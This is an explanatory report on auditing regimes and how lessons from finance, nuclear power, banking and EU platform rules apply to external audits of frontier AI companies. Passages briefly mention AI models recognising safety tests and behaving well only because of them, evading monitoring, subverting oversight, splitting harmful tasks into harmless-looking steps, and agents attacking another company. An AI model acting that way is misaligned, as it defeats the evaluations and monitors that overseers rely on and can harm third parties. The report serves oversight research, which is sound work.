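A hospital that stores patient records with a cloud company can't inspect the data centre itself, and the company couldn't host inspectors from every customer. So the company hires an accounting firm to write one report for all of them. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, written under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The auditor always examines security, and the company can choose to have the audit also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly.

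A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively those controls operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a cloud company promises to close employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. For a Type 1 report, the auditor confirms that on March 1 the company has this rule and a workable way to carry it out. For a Type 2 report, the auditor picks 25 of the people who left during the year and finds that three could still log in a week later. The auditor then judges how much those three cases show about everyone else who left.

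The Type 2 report lists the three late closures, often with the company's explanation. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if another control limited the damage, for example if nobody can log in without a company laptop and all three people had returned theirs. A customer who reads the details can disagree. But SOC 2 reports are for customers and others who know enough to interpret them, and companies typically make readers sign a confidentiality agreement first. Anyone else can read only a SOC 3 report, if the company has bought one. It gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results, so the late closures would not appear in it.

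There are good reasons to restrict the full report. A list of weak controls can help attackers, and giving outsiders inside knowledge is itself a risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But the restriction also protects companies from embarrassment and makes it hard for researchers to compare different auditors' work.

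ISO 27001 certification works on a three-year cycle. A certification body first reads the company's documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. It issues a certificate once the company has corrected any serious failures. A company certified in June 2026 would have shorter audits in 2027 and 2028 and a full reassessment by June 2029. The company pays for the audits. It usually publishes the certificate, which states which parts of the business it covers, but keeps the auditor's report private. A national accreditation body checks the certification bodies.

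ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in December 2023, follows the same cycle. To earn the certificate, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and a procedure for assessing how its systems might affect others. The standard does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop developing a model, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk could both qualify for the certificate.

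It's hard to say how well SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits work. Accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports are reviewed by another firm every three years, but there is no public series of failure rates like the PCAOB's. Okta, which manages logins for thousands of other companies, had both a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate when hackers got into its customer support system in 2023. They used a password that an employee appears to have saved in a personal Google account. No auditor promises to prevent every such mistake, and Okta's controls may have been better than most, but a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as proof that Okta was safe.

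### Nuclear power

Nuclear operators review one another in private, while a government regulator inspects them and publishes most of what it finds. The US industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators worldwide formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Members fund both organizations through dues.

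Review teams are mostly experienced staff from other nuclear plants. They spend about two weeks on site, watching control-room crews and maintenance work, interviewing people and comparing what they see with the industry's best practice. They are therefore partly judging adequacy, and can find that a plant is badly run even if it obeys every regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has traditionally visited each US plant about every two years, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) aims to review each plant at least once every four years.

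INPO rates each plant from 1 to 5 but doesn't publish the ratings. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, reported that chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting and that the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. So even without publication, a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers and raises the company's premiums.

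The argument for secrecy is that people speak more freely. A shift supervisor who expects the review to be published will probably say less about a faulty valve. US courts have protected this secrecy. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because the industry had provided them voluntarily. The drawback is that people who live near a plant can't find out what its most expert critics think of it.

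The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long stationed its own inspectors at each nuclear plant, and plant owners cover most of the agency's costs through compulsory fees. The NRC publishes its inspection reports and grades its findings by colour, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. For security inspections, it withholds details that would help an attacker, but announces whether the inspection found a problem and whether that problem was more serious than green.

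US reactors have become much more reliable since these reviews began. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one. INPO may have contributed to this, but so may tighter regulation and owners' financial incentive to keep reactors running.

Neither system caught a serious danger in time at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure water. Both sets of reviewers had visited during the years the leak went on, and the NRC had rated the plant a good performer. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant's condition. In 2006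 the plant's owner agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that its employees had misled the NRC about the state of the lid.

### Banking

Bank examiners can inspect almost any part of a bank but publish almost nothing about what they find. At the largest US banks, government examiners work on site or in dedicated teams year-round. Smaller banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months. Examiners look at whether the bank has enough capital and cash, how it would cope with a change in interest rates, and how well its managers and directors control its risks. Banks pay much of the cost through fees to their regulators, and the Federal Reserve also uses its own income.

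A bank examiner records a problem as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank must respond, but federal rules forbid it to disclose the finding or the bank's overall rating without permission. The public sees the bank's financial reports, the results of stress tests at the largest banks, and formal enforcement orders. Regulators fear that depositors who read about a weakness would withdraw their money immediately and turn a fixable problem into a collapse. Banks also answer examiners more frankly in private.

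Silicon Valley Bank is a well-documented case of what can go wrong, because the Federal Reserve published many of the confidential papers after the bank failed. The Fed's review of April 2023 set out this sequence:

- In November 2021, examiners issued six findings about how the bank managed its cash and planned for a shortage of it.
- In May 2022 they issued three more, about the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit.
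- In August 2022 they rated its governance and controls as deficient and began preparing an enforcement agreement.
- In November 2022 they issued a finding about how the bank measured its exposure to interest rates.
- On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, before the enforcement agreement was ready.

The examiners had therefore noticed most of the important weaknesses, but they underestimated how serious these were as the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The review blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also found that supervisors had not forced the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. Supervisory staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

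The bank's own models showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, beyond the limits it had set. In 2022 the bank also changed the models' assumptions so that the reported risk fell, instead of reducing the risk itself. An auditor who checked only whether the bank was within its limits could have missed this.

Shareholders and depositors knew none of the examiners' findings. Two weeks before the collapse, they received KPMG's opinion that the bank's accounts were fairly presented. KPMG could defend that opinion because the notes to the accounts disclosed large unrealised losses on the bank's bonds. But without the examiners' reports, readers could not know how poorly the bank's managers were dealing with the danger. Publishing the findings in 2021 might have pushed the managers to act, or it might have started the run earlier.

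### Large online platforms in the European Union

The nearest precedent for published audits of a technology company's governance is the audit required by Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. At least once a year, each must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act. Some duties are narrow, such as giving users a reason when it removes their posts, but others are very broad. For example, a platform must assess whether its service creates "systemic risks", such as risks to elections or to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

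The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion, which can take three forms:

- A **positive** opinion means that the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments** means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has reservations about the yardstick the platform used.
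- A **negative** opinion means that it did not comply. One negative conclusion on a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

An auditor who couldn't examine something has to explain why. Unless the opinion is entirely positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the measures, or to justify doing something else.

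The platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may first remove passages that would reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report and the reasons for each removal, so officials can compare the two versions and object if the platform removed something only because it was embarrassing. The Illinois Act does not clearly give the state the right to make that comparison for an AI company.

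The first platforms to come under the Act published their reports in late November 2024, and a second round followed a year later. Because an audit covers a year and publication can take another three months, some events in a report are about 15 months old by the time it comes out.

Negative overall opinions were common in the first round, which shows that auditors were willing to criticise companies that paid them. But a single failure makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that left a required field out of its public advertising archive gets the same opinion as one that ignored half its duties. Readers have to check the individual conclusions to see how serious the failures were. In some reports, the auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones readers cared about most.

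Researchers and campaign groups have complained mainly about the audits of systemic risk. The Act doesn't say how low a risk must be, and auditors often relied on the platform's own definitions and benchmarks. They could confirm that a platform had held the meetings and written the risk assessment, but they tested much less thoroughly whether its recommendation system was harming teenagers. Many readers had hoped this part of the audit would judge whether platforms were doing enough, but auditors largely checked compliance. Critics also worry that the large accounting firms that do much of the work have other business with the technology industry. The Act bars auditors from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters for a year before and a year after the audit.

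Some of these faults may fade with practice, since nobody had done this kind of audit before and the Commission's detailed rules for the audits took effect only in early 2024, about halfway through the first audit period. Vague duties are harder to fix, because an auditor can't measure a platform against a standard that neither lawmakers nor researchers have agreed on.

### The regimes side by side

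| Regime | What reviewers examine | How often | Who pays | Published | Held back | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public company audits | Accounts, and financial controls at larger companies | Yearly | The company | Auditor's opinions | Working papers | Failures at Enron and WorldCom led to inspection of auditors |
| PCAOB inspections | Parts of selected audits, and the firm's quality control | Yearly, or at least every three years for smaller firms | Levy on public companies, brokers and dealers | Serious deficiencies, without client names | Quality-control criticism, unless uncorrected after 12 months | Deficiency rate of 23% in 2025, down from 38%; reasons disputed |
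| SOC 2 | Security and other chosen controls | Type 1: one date. Type 2: usually 3–12 months | The company | SOC 3 summary, if the company buys one | Detailed tests and results, except to approved readers | No public failure rate |
| ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of security or AI | Three-year cycle with yearly check-ups | The company | Certificate and its scope | Audit report | No public failure rate; certified companies still suffer breaches |
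| INPO and WANO | How well a nuclear plant is run | About every two years (INPO); at least every four (WANO) | Members' dues | Very little about individual plants | Reports and ratings | Reliability improved, but the Davis-Besse leak went on for years |
| NRC | Nuclear safety and security | Continuous | Mostly fees from plant owners | Safety findings | Details of security findings | Missed the damage at Davis-Besse |
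| Bank examination | Finances, risk controls and management | Continuous at the largest banks; every 12–18 months at smaller ones | Largely fees from banks | Formal enforcement orders and some test results | Most findings and ratings | Found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but acted too slowly |
| EU Digital Services Act | Compliance with the Act, including management of systemic risk | At least yearly | The platform | Audit report and the platform's response | Confidential or security-sensitive passages, which regulators still see | Many negative opinions; weak testing of systemic risk |

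## Choosing the auditor and agreeing the terms

Few candidates have both audit experience and a good knowledge of frontier AI. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that could carry out a compliance review:

| Candidate | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
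| AI evaluation organisations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results, and one of the authors works at METR, which is itself a candidate.

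The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) audit nearly every large company and have defence clients, so they are used to guarding secrets. But they know little about frontier models. An accountant could confirm that staff ran a safety test on the right date without realising that the model had recognised the test and behaved well because of it. The Big Four may not want the work either, since the market is tiny compared with their existing business and a bad mistake could damage their reputation.

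Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, would be more likely to spot the flawed test. They have much less practice at tracing a sign-off rule through a year of records. They are also small and hold secrets that thieves would want. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive, and it has increased its spending on security.

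Security firms can check whether model weights are well protected, but they have less experience judging a board or a release committee. Ownership can also rule out a security firm, as with Mandiant, which could hardly give an independent opinion on the AI of its owner, Google. Law firms are good at interviews and internal investigations. In many places, attorney-client privilege can keep their findings confidential, which helps a company get frank advice but can prevent the public from reading the report. Specialist AI audit firms mostly check products built on models, such as the hiring tools that New York City regulates.

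A mixed team can fill these gaps. The company could hire two firms separately, a consortium, or one firm that subcontracts to the other. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation organisation, but warn that shared responsibility can leave nobody clearly accountable for a mistake. Subcontracting seems best on this point, because one firm answers for the whole report. It also fits the Illinois rule that a lead auditor must sign.

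### Choosing and paying your own auditor

An auditor may go easy on a client to keep its business. Suppose a small firm's entire income comes from five AI developers that each pay it $2 million a year. If it loses one of them over a harsh report, its income falls by 20%. The same loss would matter little to a Big Four firm, though it might matter to the partner in charge of that client. A developer can also interview several firms and pick the one that asks the fewest awkward questions. Concern for reputation discourages leniency, because a clean report from a firm known to be lenient is worth little.

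The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Those that could pollute heavily had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

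The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had three main parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

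Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

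The plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is a modest shift for a typical plant, but most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system helped most, because the plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together.

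### What carries over to AI

Central payment should be the easiest part to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pool money in a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founders and providing the first capital. But if the Forum's members also chose the assessors, the companies would still be hiring their own auditors, just collectively. In public company auditing, the levy that pays for PCAOB inspections is a partial precedent for central payment.

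Random assignment is harder with so few clients. If there were six AI companies and three qualified auditors, each auditor would draw a given company about once every three years. In the meantime, the auditor might depend on that company for benefits such as paid model testing or early access for its research, and so would still have a reason to keep the company happy. Some auditors would have conflicts of interest with some companies, which could leave only one eligible auditor. A regulator could still pick the auditor without a lottery, which would at least stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

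Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of the audit, work well for facts that can be measured again. The second team could pull the same 40 release sign-offs or rerun the same safety test. It couldn't so easily repeat an interview with a nervous engineer, or prove that a judgment about the board was wrong. Bringing a second team into the company also increases the risk of a leak.

Lenient auditing would also be harder to detect among so few AI companies. In Gujarat, there were hundreds of readings, enough to reveal a suspicious cluster just below the limit. Six favourable reports on six AI companies could mean that all six are well run or that all six auditors were lenient, and regulators would have to inspect the auditors' files to find out.

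### Terms that make an audit worth reading

As long as the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, much depends on the contract. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations of AI. It covers the evaluator's access, its independence, and how open it can be about both. AEF-1 was written for evaluations of models, so an auditor of governance would need to add to it, but it gives both sides a starting point.

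The audit's **scope** should specify the systems, period and criteria covered, and who can change them. Otherwise, a company could keep its riskiest internal model out of the audit and still advertise the result. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

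The terms should give the auditor access to documents, systems and people, and a way to request more. If the company can refuse a request, the auditor should be free to report the refusal. Companies can protect secrets by vetting the auditors, logging which files they open and giving each person only the access they need for their part of the audit.

**Publication and redaction** need separate clauses. A company with a right to approve the report can block its publication, and a company that can redact "any non-public information" can withhold nearly as much, since nearly everything an auditor learns is non-public. A safer redaction clause lists in advance the narrow categories of information the company may remove, and lets the auditor say publicly whether a redaction weakened the evidence for a conclusion.

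**Factual correction** means letting the company read a draft and point out errors. If the draft says that monitoring covered 70% of internal agents and the company produces logs showing 85%, the auditor should change the number. If the company wants "poor" changed to "developing", the auditor should refuse. The company may also need time to fix a weakness before readers learn of it. OpenAI asks its assessors for such a delay, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable if the delay has a fixed limit, but an open-ended delay lets the company hold back the finding until readers no longer care about it.

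**Conflicts of interest** include shares in the company, other paid work, job offers and close personal relationships. The contract should define "financial interest", which the Illinois Act does not define. It should also set a cooling-off period before someone who has worked for the company can audit it, and before an auditor can take a job there.

**Termination** clauses matter because an auditor who can lose access at any moment has a reason to be lenient. The contract can let the company end the audit only on stated grounds, such as a security breach, and allow the auditor to publish what it had found by then. A US public company that dismisses its auditor must tell investors within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. AI companies could agree to make similar disclosures.

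**Disputes** should end with someone the company doesn't control, such as an arbitrator with clearance to read the disputed passage.

### The 2026 arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both allowed outsiders to evaluate risk and safeguards, under terms the companies have at least partly published. These evaluations are not full governance audits, but they show what companies will currently agree to.

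| Arrangement | Scope and access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto. Can require redactions in narrow, preset categories |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less access than METR | More limited rights to publish than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert oversight | Can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
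| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring to follow | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Can request redaction of non-public information. No results on internal-only models |

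The best terms are those METR has at Anthropic. METR's staff have company laptops and desks there, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories that can be redacted. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

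These narrow categories do not apply to all of METR's reports on Anthropic, so readers have to check the terms of each one. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

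OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The pilots described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* fall short of that. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says the lab's access is not comparable. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions it worked under and will list the requests OpenAI declined. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Screening is sensible, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic.

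The ban on publishing results about internal-only models gives OpenAI a veto over an important part of Transluce's work. Transluce will test at least one such model, and the public won't learn how it did, but the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same committee is the highest level of the process for settling disputes, above OpenAI's executives, so disputes are handled entirely within the OpenAI organisation.

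Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an engineer said that staff routinely ignored a monitor's alarms, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the alarm records to report this. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain its limits an essential part of the deal.

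Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

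Goodfire's role looks the least like an audit. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An auditor that its client might buy has a conflict of interest, even if it has already refused once.

Both companies can end the work. No law requires either arrangement, and the Apollo and Transluce pilots expire after a few months unless OpenAI agrees to more. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

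### Is METR independent enough?

The sharpest criticism of the Anthropic arrangement came before Anthropic had announced the details. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answered no and gave three main reasons.

The first is METR's ties to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet that standard. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for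 METR but admits this is unproven.

METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Finally, Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR's staff know that Anthropic could dismiss them, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

Anthropic partly addressed this in its October terms, which give it no veto over METR's reports and let METR complain publicly about redactions. METR also showed some willingness to disagree in its November review. It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A team of six with good access can learn more than a much larger team that sees only what the company sends it. The team's size also matters less if METR picks a few important questions than if it tries to watch the whole company.

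Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, approaches the problem differently, though not in reply to Gyges. She worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If companies published more of the underlying evidence, other researchers could check METR's reasoning, and less would depend on METR's friendships.

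None of this addresses the social and financial ties or stops Anthropic from ending METR's access. Gyges proposes having an accounting firm review METR for conflicts of interest and publish its findings. To protect METR's access, Anthropic could sign a contract that lets it remove METR only for stated reasons.

### The shortage of auditors

There are not enough people to do this work well. METR and Apollo each have a team of six at a single company. If each of the six companies that pledged in December to hire auditors wanted a team that size from METR, METR would need 36 people, one more than its entire staff. The Illinois requirement will add to the demand from 2028.

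Tech Policy Press notes that philanthropy has paid for much of the independent assessment so far, and calls this funding unpredictable and too small to support a growing field. Accounting firms have the money and the staff, but need time to train partners who understand AI. Teams of accountants and evaluators could help, since they would learn from each other on the job.

Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of qualified auditors in the short run. Many of the people who best understand frontier AI companies have worked at one, and some still own its shares. They could sell the shares, but a two-year cooling-off period would keep them from auditing their old employer when their knowledge of it was most useful.

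## Deciding what to examine and against which criteria

The scope and criteria in the contract can settle an audit's result before anyone opens a file.

### One model, one system or the whole company

An auditor can examine a single model, a deployed system or the whole organisation. A deployed system is the model plus what the company has put around it, such as filters, monitoring and the tools the model can use. An audit of the whole organisation also covers the models that only staff use, the people who approve them and the computers they run on.

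Model audits are the most expensive and disruptive, according to Gomez and colleagues, because they need scarce AI safety specialists and can delay a release. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills needed to audit the systems around a model. Governance audits are the cheapest because their methods are well established and need little special equipment. Gomez and colleagues wrote the comparison for companies' internal auditors, but external auditors would presumably face similar differences.

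Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want auditors to treat the whole company as the main unit. Their reason is the abstraction error, or mistaking a part for the whole, which can happen in four ways:

- In portfolio blindness, the auditor examines the company's best-known product and misses a riskier one, such as a version customised for a single client and running in that client's data centre.
- In configuration drift, the auditor tests the right model with the wrong settings. The company might relax a filter after the audit, or send some users to a different model at busy times.
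- Safe parts can also make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but complete the same task when an agent splits it into twenty harmless-looking steps.
- In a boundary mismatch, the auditor checks the security of the public service while the real weakness is in the systems that store the weights.

The error can also make a company look worse than it is. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong, and an auditor who tested only the model would not know that.

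Auditing a whole company takes longer and exposes more secrets than auditing one part, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will be partial. The auditor can reduce the danger of a partial audit by listing all the company's models and major internal systems and saying which ones the audit left out. Computing records help with this list because they can show the hardware used by a large training run that nobody mentioned. The Illinois law sets a minimum scope for the companies it covers, but they can agree to a wider one.

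The auditor must also know which risks to look for. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development.
- **Unintended behaviour**, which ranges from an agent deleting critical files to a loss of human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of weights or customer data and sabotage of a model.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a chatbot's part in a user's self-harm.

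They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every case except those that didn't involve frontier AI or did little damage. This is only a modest test, since past incidents can't show whether the list covers catastrophes that haven't happened yet. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

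The choice of risks matters because the usual criteria have gaps. Brundage and colleagues judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover social harms at all. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws would have no reason to examine how a company's chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

### Turning a framework into something an auditor can check

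Safety frameworks contain many broad commitments, and the auditor needs a way to test them. According to Homewood and colleagues, the auditor can grade each commitment as written, translate it into controls, or rate the maturity of the process behind it.

Direct grading is the cheapest method. The auditor takes a commitment such as "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report" and marks the company compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Readers can match each grade to the published framework. But one auditor might accept a single email to a friendly professor as external feedback, while another might expect three written reviews. The company also learns little about what to fix. If a commitment is too vague, the auditor may have to report that compliance can't be determined.

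The company first states an objective, meaning the result that must hold for it to keep its commitment, and then designs controls, which are specific steps to achieve that result. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) stays accurate after release. Their five controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a check-in meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random selection of controls and reports any that staff did not carry out.

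Staff find specific controls easier to follow than a broad promise, and if one fails, the company can repair it. But the company has to design and implement the controls before the audit, perhaps with help from an expensive consulting firm. Controls can also be too rigid. Staff might hold every quarterly meeting and still respond too slowly to a danger that appeared between meetings. Anthropic says in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Rigidity is less of a problem for sign-offs and record-keeping, which change little from one model to the next.

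For a maturity rating, the auditor places each process on a scale, usually with five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply such a scale to a company's promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the company makes few or no forecasts. At level 2, it makes them regularly, and managers give them some consideration. At level 3, it makes them consistently, and managers fully integrate them into their decisions. Level 3 is often the target, since few processes need to reach level 5, where the company's forecasts would consistently match those of the world's best forecasters.

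Maturity ratings suit complex processes that are hard to reduce to a yes or no, and they show a company how to improve. But the scale is expensive to create, companies rarely use one to assess compliance, and the ratings can draw attention away from simple one-off repairs. A good overall rating can also hide a single important lapse. Homewood and colleagues suggest direct grading for a minimal review and controls for more ambitious ones, and none of their suggested packages includes maturity ratings.

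### A worked example

A company might promise to "review risk assessments before extensive internal use of a model". California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to make this promise, because it requires a company's framework to describe the risk assessments and safeguards it has in place before it uses a frontier model extensively in-house (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The timing matters because a review can't undo what an agent did during a month with access to the company's code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use instead of after it.

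The promise doesn't specify who does the review or what "extensive" means. The company could define extensive use as use by more than 50 employees, or by any agent that can change the company's code without supervision. The objective would then be that no model goes beyond either limit until someone with the power to refuse has read an up-to-date assessment of the risks of using it internally. Five controls could support this:

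| Control | Evidence it should leave | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A register lists every model that staff can run, its number of users and its permissions | The register and access logs | A model appears in the logs but not in the register |
| Staff write an assessment of this version of the model, including the risk that it evades monitoring | A dated assessment with a version number and test results | Staff assessed an earlier version, or only the risks of public release |
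| A reviewer from outside the project reads the assessment and approves or refuses | Written comments, the decision and an organisation chart | The reviewer reports to the project's manager, or approved the model without opening the assessment |
| The access system blocks use beyond either limit until the reviewer approves | The system's settings, a log of changes and the time of approval | Use went beyond a limit before approval, without a valid override |
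| Only a named executive can override the block, for up to seven days, and must tell the board | A log of overrides and board papers | Someone else overrode the block, an override lasted longer, or the board never heard of it |

The company and the auditor should agree on the last column before the audit starts. Otherwise, the company could argue afterwards that a few days of use by 80 people was not "extensive".

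In a hypothetical year, 12 models exceed the limits, and all five controls work for 11 of them. The reviewer approves the twelfth on March 10. But according to the logs, an engineer lifted the block on March 6 without going through the executive, and 80 employees used the model before the reviewer approved it.

An auditor who graded the commitment directly might write "partially compliant", which is fair but not very informative. On a maturity scale, the process might get level 2 because staff had documented it and usually followed it. An auditor who examined the controls can report that the block failed once because engineers could remove it themselves. The company can fix that by revoking their permission to remove it.

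The early start may have done no harm, since the reviewer approved the model anyway. But any engineer could have done the same with a model that the reviewer was about to refuse. The auditor should therefore report both the late approval and the flaw in the control's design, which is more likely to be material.

Anthropic's policy shows why the exact wording of a commitment matters. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already publicly analysed. An auditor can easily check whether Anthropic met that deadline, but this would not show whether anyone reviewed the risks before staff started using the model. To check that, the auditor would have to look at the approvals of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy and approves relevant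 deployment decisions.

### How much confidence an audit can give

The imaginary auditor found the early start because the logs were complete and honest. How far an auditor has to take that on trust is the main difference between the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose:

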